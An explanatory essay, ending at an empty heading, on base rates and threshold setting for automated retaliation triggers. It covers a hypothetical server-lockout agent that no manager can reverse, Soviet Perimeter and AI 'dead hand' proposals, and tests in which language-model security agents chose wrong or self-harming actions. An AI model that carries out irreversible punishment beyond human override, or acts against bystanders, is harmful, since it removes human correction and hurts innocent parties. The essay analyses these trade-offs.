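# Base rates and threshold setting for AI retaliation triggers

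## What a retaliation trigger is and how its errors are measured

A retaliation trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that carries out a punishment when a detector's score passes a threshold. It is a form of deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening to punish it. The act, such as a missile attack or a breach of contract, is called the provocation. Because evidence of a provocation is never perfect, a trigger will sometimes punish an innocent party and sometimes fail to punish a guilty one. How often it makes each mistake depends on where its owner sets the threshold. Two theories bear on that choice: signal detection theory, which describes how the two errors trade off against each other, and game theory, which describes what an adversary does once it knows the rule.

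### Why an agent would bind itself

Retaliation usually harms the retaliator too. It comes after the original harm is done and may only add to the victim's losses, so an adversary can reasonably suspect that the victim will decide against it. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, call it irrational to use them against a state that can strike back, because the likely result is one's own destruction. Yet a threat works only if its target believes that the punishment will follow, or at least sees an unacceptable risk that it will.

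One solution is to remove the later choice. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car, that driver can no longer swerve, and the other driver, seeing this, has a strong reason to. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation can commit a state in a similar way, since a program executes its rule regardless of the consequences, unless its designers have programmed it to consider them. A committed agent is one that will follow its rule even when doing so no longer serves its interests.

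A commitment to retaliate automatically deters an adversary only if the adversary can see that it has been made. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that automation resides in software, and that a state can hardly demonstrate before a crisis what its software will do. A state that bound itself but could not prove it would give up its freedom to hold back and gain little deterrence.

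### The parts of a trigger

A retaliation trigger needs a sensor, a way to turn the sensor's readings into a single number (the score), a threshold for the score, and a punishment. A check is one occasion on which the trigger produces a score and compares it with the threshold to determine whether it fires.

Suppose two companies let their software agents share a pool of servers, under an agreement that caps what each side may use. Every night the first company's agent reads the usage logs and computes a score for how far the partner seems to have gone over its cap. The logs are noisy because some jobs are recorded late or under the wrong account. If the score passes a threshold, the agent locks the partner out for a month, and no manager on either side can reverse it. The first company also loses access to the partner's servers for that month, so the partner might not believe the threat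 if a manager had to approve each lockout.

Any check has one of four outcomes.

| | Trigger fires | Trigger does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Provocation | Hit | Miss |
| No provocation | Misfire | Correct silence |

In this case, a misfire locks out a partner that kept the agreement, and a miss lets an overrun go unpunished. The usual term for a misfire in signal detection theory is "false alarm", but a retaliation trigger also carries out the punishment when it raises the alarm.

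### Perimeter

The best-known real system of roughly this kind is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union developed so that its missiles would still launch if an American first strike killed its leaders. Horowitz and colleagues describe how it worked, based on interviews with former Soviet officers and later reporting. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. A network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would then register any nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, the system checked for communications with the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set period of about 15 minutes to an hour, launch authority passed to duty officers in an underground bunker. Those officers could launch command rockets, which would transmit launch codes to the missile silos as they flew over the country. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic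 Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on the Russian command system, also lists the supreme commander's prior authorisation as a condition for any retaliation without a direct order.

In this account a person takes the last step, so Perimeter is not a full retaliation trigger. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general and former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, gave a different account in a December 1992 interview. He said the system would launch every remaining missile automatically, without anyone pushing a button, even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes a summary of the interview made from notes. When the interviewer asked whether something like an earthquake could trigger the system by accident, Korobushin replied that it was not on and was meant only for a crisis.

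The book chapter contradicts him. It reports that the original plan included automatic launch of the command rockets, but the planners rejected that version because of the danger that nobody could stop the sequence once it had begun. By all indications, the Soviet Union never deployed it. The disagreement may be partly about which button Korobushin meant. Once the command rockets were in the air, silo missiles could launch without any action by their crews, and his remark would be true of that stage. The evidence is thin either way (an hour's talk with one general against a few unclassified reports), though most later writers accept the version with an officer in the bunker.

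An officer who lets half of all alarms through, with no means of telling real ones from false ones, halves both the hits and the misfires. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, notes that the officer would have little to go on beyond the system's own indications of an explosion and a dead line. Outside knowledge helps, as it did in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. Messmer recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that Petrov thought a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and knew that the system was new and relatively untested.

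Barrett also works out what would have to happen for Perimeter to cause a launch by mistake. Russian leaders must perceive a crisis and switch the system on. Then something near Moscow, such as a meteoroid or a terrorist's bomb, must resemble a nuclear explosion, and the communication lines must fail at about the same time. Finally, the officer must let the launch proceed. Each of these events is plausible on its own. About eight asteroids a year explode with an energy of at least one kiloton, though very few do so near Moscow.

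The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the country it was supposed to deter, which makes it an odd example of a threat. According to former Soviet officers whose reports Horowitz and colleagues cite, the system was actually meant to influence the Soviet leadership. Leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths would feel less pressure to launch at once on an ambiguous warning.

### What exists and what is only a proposal

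As of early 2026, no nuclear system is publicly confirmed to retaliate without a human decision. Schwartz and Horowitz (January 2026) class Perimeter as semi-autonomous and think it may still be active in some form. They add that the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He also describes the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi, which reserves launch decisions for humans, as nonbinding. Perimeter stayed secret for a long time, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak reason to think no such system exists.

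The fully automatic version is an American proposal. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue from the shrinking time between a missile's launch and its arrival, which may be six minutes for some hypersonic missiles. They propose that the president decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect the attack, select the matching response and direct the forces. Perimeter is close to a dead man's switch, whereas the American system would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. The proposal is more tentative than its title suggests, as it is one of four options in the article. Lowther and McGiffin also concede that AI has had numerous failures and that nuclear war offers no repeated trials to learn from. A reply in War on the Rocks, which also published the article, called such a system "a recipe for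 disaster".

About five years later, the pair filled in the design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A new president would review a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only suggest the preselected response that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, it would execute that response. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary. Wherever the system relied on AI to assess data, several algorithms of different design would have to agree before the assessment went forward. Any disagreement would bring in a human, even in automatic mode.

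The server agent is an invention for the sake of illustration, though it asks for nothing beyond ordinary software.

### Measuring the errors

Two probabilities describe how a trigger performs. The hit rate, H, is the probability that it fires when there is a provocation. The misfire rate, F, is the probability that it fires at a check when there is none. The base rate, π, is the probability that a provocation is taking place at a given check. H and F depend on the detector and its threshold, while π depends on outside events, particularly what the adversary chooses to do. Precision, the share of firings that occur in response to a real provocation, depends on all three.

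Raising the threshold lowers F, but it also lowers H. Nuclear planners call a version of this problem the always-never dilemma. A force must always be ready to launch on order and must never launch by accident or without authority. Horowitz and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who considers it effectively impossible to meet both demands. By the same account, Chinese officials worry more that a warning system will miss a real attack, while American officials worry more that it will report an imaginary one. Barrett describes two launch postures that differ mainly in their thresholds. "Launch on warning" requires less evidence of an attack than "launch under attack" and generally has a higher potential for false indications.

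How bad the trade-off is depends on how far apart the scores lie with and without a provocation. The separation, d′ (read "d prime"), is the distance between the two average scores, in standard deviations of the noise. If the noise follows the normal distribution (the bell curve) and the average score without a provocation is zero, a threshold t gives

F = 1 − Φ(t)

H = 1 − Φ(t − d′)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

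As the threshold falls from very high to very low, the points (F, H), with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical, trace a curve from the bottom left corner, where the trigger never fires, to the top right, where it fires at every check. This is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. With zero separation, the curve is the diagonal H = F, and the trigger fires as often at the innocent as at the guilty. Greater separation bends the curve towards the top left corner, where H is 1 and F is 0. Changing the threshold only moves the trigger along its curve, so reaching a higher curve requires a better detector. At a misfire rate of 0.135%, a separation of 4 gives a hit rate of 84%, and a separation of 2 gives 16%.

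### The running example

All the calculations below use the same numbers. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is 0 without a provocation and 4 with one, so the separation is 4. The trigger runs one check a day.

| Threshold | Hit rate H | Misfire rate F |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 84% | 0.135% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.0032% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.000029% |

This is a very good detector. With the threshold at 2, halfway between the two means, it misses only 2.3% of provocations and misfires on only 2.3% of innocent checks. But the checks are daily, so it misfires about eight times a year. A threshold of 3 reduces that to roughly once every two years, and a threshold of 4 to once in about 86 years. Raising the threshold also makes the detector miss more provocations. Going from 2 to 3 divides the misfire rate by about 17 and lowers the hit rate by 14 percentage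 points; going from 3 to 4 divides the misfire rate by a little over 40 and lowers the hit rate by another 34 points.

The numbers are illustrative, and no real system lies behind them. For a nuclear trigger nobody could fill in the table from data. The misfire rate is the easier column, because an owner can run the detector through quiet days and count. The hit rate needs recorded provocations, and Horowitz and colleagues observe that there are no data at all on what reliably indicates an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack. (The company with the servers is better off, since it could stage a few overruns and see what its agent reports.)

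The bottom row is especially doubtful. A misfire rate of 0.000029% means one misfire in about 9,500 years of daily checks, which no test could confirm. The figure also holds only if the noise still follows the bell curve five standard deviations from the mean. In practice, false alarms often have causes that no bell curve describes. Barrett recounts that in 1979 a training tape, played by mistake on the computers of the North American air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile strike.

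## Why most alarms are false when provocations are rare

With its threshold at 2, the detector in the running example is right 97.7% of the time, whether the partner broke the agreement or kept it. But if the partner breaks the agreement on only one night in 10,000, the chance that it did so on a night when the alarm fires is about 0.4%. A company that concludes from the detector's accuracy alone that its partner is almost certainly guilty commits the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how common provocations are.

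### From error rates to precision

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million checks include 100 with a provocation and 999,900 without one. At threshold 2, the trigger fires on about 97.7% of the checks with a provocation, producing about 98 hits, and on about 2.3% of the rest, producing about 22,700 false alarms. Only about 98 of the roughly 22,800 firings are responses to a real provocation.

The same count works for any numbers. Hits make up a share πH of all checks and misfires a share (1 − π)F, so

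precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

Bayes' rule converts the probability of an alarm given a provocation into the probability of a provocation given an alarm. If the system checks once a day and each check has probability F of raising a false alarm, the average wait between false alarms is about 1/F days.

| Threshold | Hits per million checks | Misfires per million checks | Precision | Average wait between misfires |
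|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 22,700 | 0.4% | 44 days (about eight a year) |
| 3 | 84 | 1,350 | 6% | 2 years |
| 4 | 50 | 32 | 61% | 86 years |
| 5 | 16 | 0.3 | 98% | 9,500 years |

At threshold 3, the trigger misfires once every two years on average, while real provocations come only once in 27 years. Wrongful retaliations therefore outnumber justified ones by about 16 to 1. Because these intervals are averages, a misfire can also come much earlier than expected. Even at threshold 4, the trigger has an 11% chance of misfiring at least once in its first ten years.

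Dividing hits by misfires gives the odds that an alarm is real:

odds = π/(1 − π) × H/F

The second factor, H/F, is a likelihood ratio. It is how many times more probable an observation (here, the trigger firing) is with a provocation than without one. At threshold 3 it is about 620, which is strong evidence but only raises the odds of a provocation from 1:9,999 to about 1:16. An alarm is more likely true than false only if H/F exceeds 9,999. Since H cannot be greater than 1, F has to be smaller than about 1 in 10,000, which is the base rate. Catching more provocations barely helps. If the trigger at threshold 3 caught all of them instead of 84%, precision would rise from 5.9% to 6.9%.

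Precision is an average over all alarms, and some alarms are more likely to be real than others. At threshold 4, 61% of alarms are real, but an alarm whose score only just reaches 4 has a 23% chance of being real.

### Two rates that share a name

At threshold 3, the trigger fires on 0.135% of quiet checks, and 94% of its alarms are false. People call both numbers the "false positive rate" or the "false alarm rate", and a reader who confuses them will be wrong by a factor of about 700.

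The confusion is common in computer security. Erbacher (2022) collected published definitions of "false alarm rate" in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. Some authors divide the false alarms by all innocent cases, which gives F, and others divide them by all alarms, which gives one minus precision. A few formulas also count missed attacks, which raise no alarm. He also found a paper that compares detection rates from three earlier papers, each of which used a different formula.

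Surveys need the same care. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) cites surveys that put false alerts at between 20% and 32%, and Erbacher cites one that puts them at 52%. These are shares of alarms, not values of F. A trigger with an F of 20% would lock out an innocent partner every five days. The survey figures are also surprisingly low. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) states that analysts at large organisations process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. Much of the gap probably comes from what people count as false. A rule may correctly spot a suspicious pattern in legitimate activity, and a survey respondent might not call that a false alarm. For a retaliation trigger it would be one, because the partner did nothing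 wrong.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' rule to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. Its example is a hypothetical small site with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day. The paper assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Therefore 20 records in a million contain traces of an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

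If a detector at this site catches every intrusion and misfires on 1 in 100,000 innocent events, two thirds of its alarms are real. With a more realistic hit rate of 70%, that share falls to 58%. If the misfire rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the misfire rate limits such a detector's usefulness much more than the hit rate does.

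He then compared his requirement with published tests. Several detectors raised false alarms ten to a thousand times too often. A few came close to the requirement, though he left open whether they would do as well in the field. The weakest part of the argument is the base rate, which he acknowledges was his own estimate. He also had to decide what counts as one event, and chose ten log records.

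How often an agent checks matters for a retaliation trigger as well. Suppose the server agent checked every hour instead of every night, with the threshold still at 4, and each overrun showed up in only one of the hours. The number of overruns would stay the same, but there would be 24 times as many checks without an overrun. The agent would then misfire about once every three and a half years instead of once every 86, and its precision would fall from 61% to 6%.

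When the trigger does not fire at threshold 4, the chance that a provocation took place is only 1 in 20,000, even though the trigger misses half of all provocations. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. The low figure offers the owner little reassurance, because the chance was only 1 in 10,000 before the check.

In his re-examination, Erbacher considered a large organisation with 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day (a 2011 figure) and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of data packets. One analyst can check about 12 alarms an hour, so the organisation would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift to handle this one tool's false alarms. This is an extreme case because it treats each flagged packet as a separate alarm, and Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller for tools that look at whole sessions. He estimated that the best misfire rates had improved only about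 tenfold in the two decades since Axelsson wrote, while the volume of data had grown by much more.

Axelsson feared that the person receiving the alarms would learn to ignore them. A retaliation trigger has no such person, so every alarm, including false ones, would lead to punishment.

### Recent tests of automated security response

Security teams have begun to let language models sort alarms and, in some trials, choose how to respond. A program that cuts an uncompromised computer off the network does immediate harm, as does a retaliation trigger that fires on a false alarm. Several groups published measurements in 2026, but attacks were very common in their tests, so the measured precision is higher than it would be at a low base rate.

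Tsegai and colleagues replayed logs from a four-day attack scenario and sampled 225 alerts that belonged to the attack and 1,022 that did not. Five standard ways of using a language model to investigate alerts each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The group's own design, AIDA, in which several agents challenge one another's conclusions, missed only 3.1%, and about 95% of the alerts it passed on to analysts were real. These results imply that it wrongly passed on about a dozen of the non-attack alerts, for an F of a little over 1%. With the same H and F at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, precision would be under 1%. This comparison is harsh because AIDA handles only alerts that another detector has already picked out, and attacks are more common among those than in raw logs.

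A balanced test set exaggerates a detector's reliability even more. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) includes a test with 50 true alerts and 50 false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified all the true alerts and 46 of the false ones, so 93% of the alerts it accepted were real. If only one alert in 10,000 were true, the same error rates would reduce that figure to about 0.1%.

The most detailed measurements come from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which simulated the logs of a large cloud provider with more than 400,000 events a day. Simple rules that look for known bad patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A complete system, in which a language model may dismiss alerts only within fixed limits, found 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, or about 1.4 per 100,000 events, which is close to the rate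 that Axelsson had asked for. However, the simulated company had more than 40 attacks a day. With two a day, as in Axelsson's example, the system would have found about one a day alongside nearly six false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would have been real.

In two other trials, language models chose the response themselves. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a test in which a small model, GPT-4o mini, read raw security logs during a live attack. The researchers recorded the actions it chose but did not carry them out. Only 18 of its 469 actions (3.8%) had the right target, and 313 would have isolated the defender's own machine. A version that received only filtered signals chose four actions during the same attack, all correct. One attack is weak evidence, but the result fits the arithmetic, since most log entries are innocent even during an attack and filtering raises the share that are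 malicious.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four leading models on 40 simulated incidents each and reports "false positive rates" of 45% to 82.5%. Here the term instead means the share of incidents in which a model took at least one wrong action. Every incident contained a real attack, so the test shows that the models often acted against bystanders as well as the attacker, but it cannot show how often they would act when there was no attack.

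### What a classifier's "99% certain" means

Many detectors are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and output a probability. Developers often train them on equal numbers of provocations and innocent cases, because a classifier trained mostly on innocent cases can score well by labelling everything innocent. The probability it outputs then applies to a population in which half of all cases are provocations. An output of 99% means that the evidence is 99 times as likely to come from a provocation as from an innocent case. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds of a provocation are 1 to 9,999 before considering the evidence and 99 to 9,999 afterwards, which is a probability of about 1%.

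Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the classic treatment of this problem. In terms of odds, the correction is

corrected odds = reported odds × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

where π₀ is the share of provocations in the training data. With balanced data the last bracket equals 1. An output of 99.99% then corresponds to even odds, and only an output of about 99.9999% corresponds to a real 99%.

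Few classifiers can be trusted to that many decimal places. One malware detector that Canale tested was almost perfect on familiar kinds of files, but it scored 18% of harmless files above 0.999 when they were built with a set of programming tools that he had left out of its training.

The correction also cannot make a detector better. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that when there are only two classes, adjusting the output for a new base rate is the same as moving the threshold. The trigger therefore stays on the same ROC curve. An owner who has measured H and F at the chosen threshold can put them straight into the precision formula without the correction. The correction matters when somebody reads the output as a probability, for example by setting the trigger to fire whenever the output reaches 99%.

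Correcting for a new base rate also requires that provocations and innocent behaviour each look the same in use as they did in training, so that only their proportions differ. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, finds that SMOTE, a popular way of balancing data, breaks this condition. It creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones, which changes what that class looks like as well as how common it is. Liu recommends recalibrating such classifiers on held-out real data. That is good advice for fraud or disease, where real cases exist (Liu's most imbalanced data set had 34), but the owner of a retaliation trigger may have none. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) adds that knowing the new base rate is not enough to determine the correction, because more than one adjustment will match it. The condition also fails if an adversary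 switches to a new method of provocation, and no work on old data can repair that.

### Certifying a very low misfire rate

Suppose the company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that F is below 0.0032%, the value in the table for threshold 4. If F were exactly 0.0032%, the probability of n independent quiet checks without a misfire would be (1 − F)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/F, or roughly 95,000 checks. At one check a night, that takes 260 years. A single misfire raises the requirement to about 150,000 checks. A detector that only just meets the standard, with an F of exactly 0.0032%, would fail the test 95% of the time. For threshold 3, the company would need about 2,200 clean checks, or six years.

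The formula also helps interpret published results. In a second test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 correctly rejected all 30 false alerts, but a perfect score on 30 cases shows only that the misfire rate is probably below 10%.

The company could save time by testing the same agent on one year of logs from each of 260 partnerships, or by replaying old logs. But the calculation assumes that the checks are independent. Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018) note in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* that engineers usually make this assumption when they calculate false alarm rates for industrial attack detectors, and that it has led to consistent errors in simulations. A fault in the accounting software might produce a high score on thirty nights in a row. If every partnership runs that software, all 260 will show the fault at the same time. If the fault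 did not occur during the test year, the 95,000 clean checks will contain no sign of it.

A threshold that meets its target F when it is set may not meet it later. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of data, set its threshold for an F of 0.1% and ran it on the following eleven months. In two of those months the actual F was 0.35% and 0.62%, although its overall ability to rank harmful files above harmless ones had barely changed. A sixfold increase in F at threshold 4 would cut the running example's precision from 61% to about 20%.

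### Measuring the hit rate

The company would need about 100 provocations to estimate H to within ten percentage points, but it sees one every 27 years. Any realistic estimate has to come from staged provocations or cases elsewhere.

Staged provocations may be easier to detect than real ones. Axelsson discusses a large evaluation for DARPA, the American military research agency, in which the organisers inserted known attacks into simulated network traffic. The best detectors did well overall, but their hit rates fell sharply on new kinds of attack, while their misfire rates did not rise. He suspected this was because the organisers had changed the attacks between training and testing but not the innocent traffic. If so, the test overstated both how well the detectors recognised attacks and how well they avoided misfiring on unfamiliar innocent traffic.

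Canale's results show a similar drop. His complete system found 88% of attacks of the types he had tuned its rules for, but only 17% of the types he had held back. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, his systems detected a team hired to play the attacker only once within the permitted number of false alarms. This was a harder task than the simulation because the data came from a single type of log. Still, the 88% hit rate would badly overstate the chance of detecting a new kind of attack, and an adversary trying to avoid punishment has every reason to choose one.

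The base rate is no easier to estimate. At threshold 4, the trigger would have a precision of 94% if provocations came once in 1,000 checks, but 14% if they came once in 100,000. Thirty years of nightly checks without a provocation would only show that the rate is probably below about 1 in 3,700, so most of that range would still be possible.

### Why low precision does not prove the threshold wrong

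A trigger with a precision of 6% does not necessarily have its threshold too low, even though a rule that punishes an innocent party 94 times out of 100 looks indefensible. When provocations are rare, even an accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms.

Precision doesn't measure how much harm each kind of error does. If the server agent locked the partner out for a minute instead of a month, one wrongful lockout every two years would hardly matter. With nuclear weapons, a precision of 98% would still mean that one launch in fifty would answer a provocation that never happened. A trigger can also reach high precision by rarely firing. At threshold 5, nearly every alarm is real, but the trigger misses 84% of provocations. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in computer security, where acting on every signal is costly because so many are false,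 but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

Precision also doesn't measure how the threat affects the adversary. Galinkin and colleagues observe that responding when no attacker is present has a downside and brings no reward. That is true of a single misfire judged after the fact, but the rule that produced it may have prevented provocations, which a count of alarms doesn't include. If the threat deterred every provocation, every response would be a misfire and precision would be zero.

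## Why the standard rule for setting a threshold fails for retaliation

Unlike precision, signal detection theory's standard rule for setting a threshold accounts for how much harm each kind of error does. The rule suits radar, for which engineers first developed the theory, and medical tests. For retaliation, however, it often sets the threshold so high that the trigger never fires.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

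Let p be the probability that a provocation took place, given the score. Firing is at least as good as holding back when

p × (value of retaliating after a provocation − value of not retaliating) ≥ (1 − p) × (value of correct restraint − value of a misfire)

The left side is the gain from firing if the provocation was real, weighted by the chance that it was. The right side is the loss from firing if there was no provocation, weighted by the chance of that. By Bayes' rule, the odds p/(1 − p) equal π/(1 − π) times the likelihood ratio of the score. Substituting this and rearranging gives the rule: fire when the likelihood ratio is at least

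[(1 − π)/π] × [(value of correct restraint − value of a misfire) / (value of retaliating after a provocation − value of not retaliating)]

The likelihood ratio here belongs to the exact score. It is the height of the bell curve for provocations divided by the height of the curve for innocent checks. In the running example, a score of x has a likelihood ratio of e^(4x − 8), which is 1 at a score of 2, where the curves cross, and about 3,000 at a score of 4. The threshold is the score at which the ratio reaches the required value. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the rule gives these results:

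| Cost of a misfire, relative to a miss | Probability of provocation required | Threshold | Hit rate | Average wait between misfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 4.3 | 38% | 325 years |
| 10 times | 91% | 4.9 | 19% | 5,100 years |
| 100 times | 99% | 5.45 | 7% | 110,000 years |

In *Burden of Proof*, an article on how strong the evidence in court should have to be, Kaplow (2012) derives a condition of the same form for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver or approve a drug. He points out that no single probability suits every such decision. For example, a cheap immunisation can be worthwhile for someone with less than a one in a thousand chance of catching the disease, while a dangerous experimental treatment can be a mistake even for a patient with a 90% chance of dying without it.

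The standard rule takes the base rate as given, but the threshold for retaliation may affect how often partners break the agreement. A partner that learns it has a 93% chance of escaping punishment for overrunning its cap, as in the bottom row of the table, may well overrun it more often. Medicine does not have this problem, since demanding stronger evidence before operating does not make a tumour more likely to grow.

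### When no evidence is strong enough

The rule also assumes that retaliating after a real provocation is better than doing nothing. Suppose an overrun costs the first company $50,000 and a month without the partner's servers costs it $10,000. After an overrun, the company loses $60,000 if it locks the partner out and $50,000 if it does not. If there was no overrun, a lockout still costs it $10,000. A lockout therefore leaves the company $10,000 worse off whether or not there was an overrun, so no score could justify it, and neither could a full confession from the partner.

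Putting these numbers straight into the formula gives the opposite of the correct answer. The denominator is −10, so the required likelihood ratio is negative and every score passes. But dividing by a negative number reverses an inequality, so the formula holds only when the denominator is positive. Software that calculates its own threshold would need to check the denominator's sign.

Slantchev (2014) writes in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* that the biggest problem with threats is the lack of an incentive to follow through. He adds that a threat burdens its maker only if it fails, since a successful threat requires no further action.

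### The case for choosing the threshold in advance

An ex post judgement is one made after the alarm has sounded, and an ex ante judgement is one made before the adversary chooses what to do. The likelihood-ratio rule is an ex post rule. The argument against using it for retaliation runs as follows:

1. After a provocation, retaliating costs the agent something and recovers nothing.
2. An agent that weighs only the consequences of its next action will therefore never retaliate, however strong the evidence.
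3. An adversary that expects no retaliation has nothing to fear from the threat.
4. A rule that the agent cannot revoke, and that the adversary knows about, gives the adversary a reason to hold back.
5. The provocations that such a rule prevents never show up at any check, so a comparison made after an alarm cannot count them.

If all this is right, the agent should choose its threshold ex ante, by comparing everything that would follow from one rule with everything that would follow from another. For the company, the yearly value of a trigger is

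(overruns prevented × 50) − (lockouts, deserved or not × 10)

At threshold 3, the trigger misfires about once every two years, which costs about 5 a year. Deserved lockouts are so rare that they add only 0.3. The trigger pays for itself if it prevents about one overrun every ten years. Overruns happen once in 27 years with the trigger, so they would have to happen about once every seven years without it. That seems quite possible, so the trigger could be worth having even though 94% of its alarms are false and every lockout loses money.

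The argument does not make any particular lockout sensible. When the alarm sounds, the managers would be right to think that cancelling the lockout would leave the company better off, but the rule works only because they cannot cancel it.

An ex ante agent should still score evidence by its likelihood ratio, but it needs a different justification for the cut-off. As Kaplow notes, the Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that ranking evidence by likelihood ratio gives the lowest rate of one error for any fixed rate of the other.

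### Retaliation that gains something afterwards

The claim that retaliation recovers nothing is the easiest to dispute. Suppose the partner is likely to keep overrunning its cap, and locking it out for a month saves the company 30. Retaliation after an overrun then gains 20 overall, a misfire still costs 10, and the likelihood-ratio rule gives a threshold of about 4.1. Similarly, a nuclear strike that destroyed missiles the attacker had not yet launched could save lives. This argument is much weaker for a system such as Perimeter, which was meant for use after the leaders were dead.

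Kaplow discusses punishments, such as prison, that both deter crime and stop the offender from committing more crimes while locked up. He concludes that the best threshold in these cases comes from adding the benefits of deterrence to those of disabling the offender, and doing the same with the costs. A company that used the likelihood-ratio rule because lockouts stop further overruns would get a usable threshold, but it would leave out the benefits of deterrence.

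An agent can also give itself a reason to retaliate in advance. Slantchev's example is the American troops stationed in Western Europe during the Cold War. They were too few to defeat the Red Army, but a Soviet invasion would have had to kill tens of thousands of them, and the United States was very unlikely to accept that calmly. A public promise can work in a similar way if breaking it would be humiliating. Political scientists call the penalty for backing down an audience cost. If the company would lose 25 in standing by letting a known overrun pass, then retaliating, which used to be 10 worse than doing nothing, becomes 15 better.

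*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on audience costs. It finds support for the claim that they exist, but much less for the claim that they are usually large enough to commit a state to fight. Audience costs also depend on detection, because nobody can blame the company for ignoring an overrun they don't know about.

### Reputation as an alternative to commitment

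An agent that expects further provocations may retaliate to discourage them. The standard model of this is the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A monopolist faces a series of possible competitors, who decide in turn whether to enter its market. Each competitor profits from entering if the monopolist gives way and loses money if the monopolist fights. The monopolist earns less by fighting than by giving way.

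In the last period the monopolist has no later competitors to impress, so it gives way. The second-to-last competitor knows that a fight could not change this, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the monopolist never fights and every competitor enters. Selten thought this implausible, because competitors who had seen several fights would surely become cautious.

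In separate 1982 papers, Kreps and Wilson and Milgrom and Roberts proposed a solution. They assumed a small chance that the monopolist is "tough" and always fights. An ordinary monopolist then has a reason to fight early on, so that competitors will think it is tough. If enough periods remain, even a small chance of toughness keeps all the early competitors out.

*Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds news to this model. After each period, everyone sees a noisy signal of whether the monopolist is tough. If the monopolist is ordinary, the news gradually reduces any reputation it has built, which makes fighting for a reputation less attractive. The paper proves that full deterrence does not emerge if fighting costs more than a certain amount, however many periods the game lasts. This limit stays finite even as the monopolist becomes almost perfectly patient, although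 permanent deterrence would then be worth an unlimited amount to it.

A company with thirty partners might therefore lock one of them out to impress the other 29, even if it had not committed to doing so beforehand. The denominator in the likelihood-ratio rule could then be positive. But to calculate it, the company would have to estimate how the other partners will respond to what it does now, and choosing a threshold in advance requires the same kind of estimate.

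Reputation helps least when retaliating would do the retaliator the most harm or when there may be no next time. Both are true of nuclear war. In the last period of Dilmé and Kolb's model, an ordinary monopolist always gives way to a competitor that enters. A competitor therefore stays out only if it thinks there is a high enough chance that the monopolist is tough and will fight regardless. If the competitor would gain as much from unopposed entry as it would lose in a fight, that chance must be more than 50%. A commitment that the adversary can verify avoids this problem, because once competitors in the model are certain that the monopolist is tough, none of them ever enters.

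In the chain-store game, everyone sees whether a competitor has entered, so the incumbent never retaliates by mistake. With a noisy detector, the other partners might see a lockout but not the logs behind it. A wrongful lockout could then make the company look tough, but it could also make partners think that keeping the agreement does little to protect them from a lockout. We cannot tell from the game's reputation results which effect would be larger.

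### When binding oneself backfires

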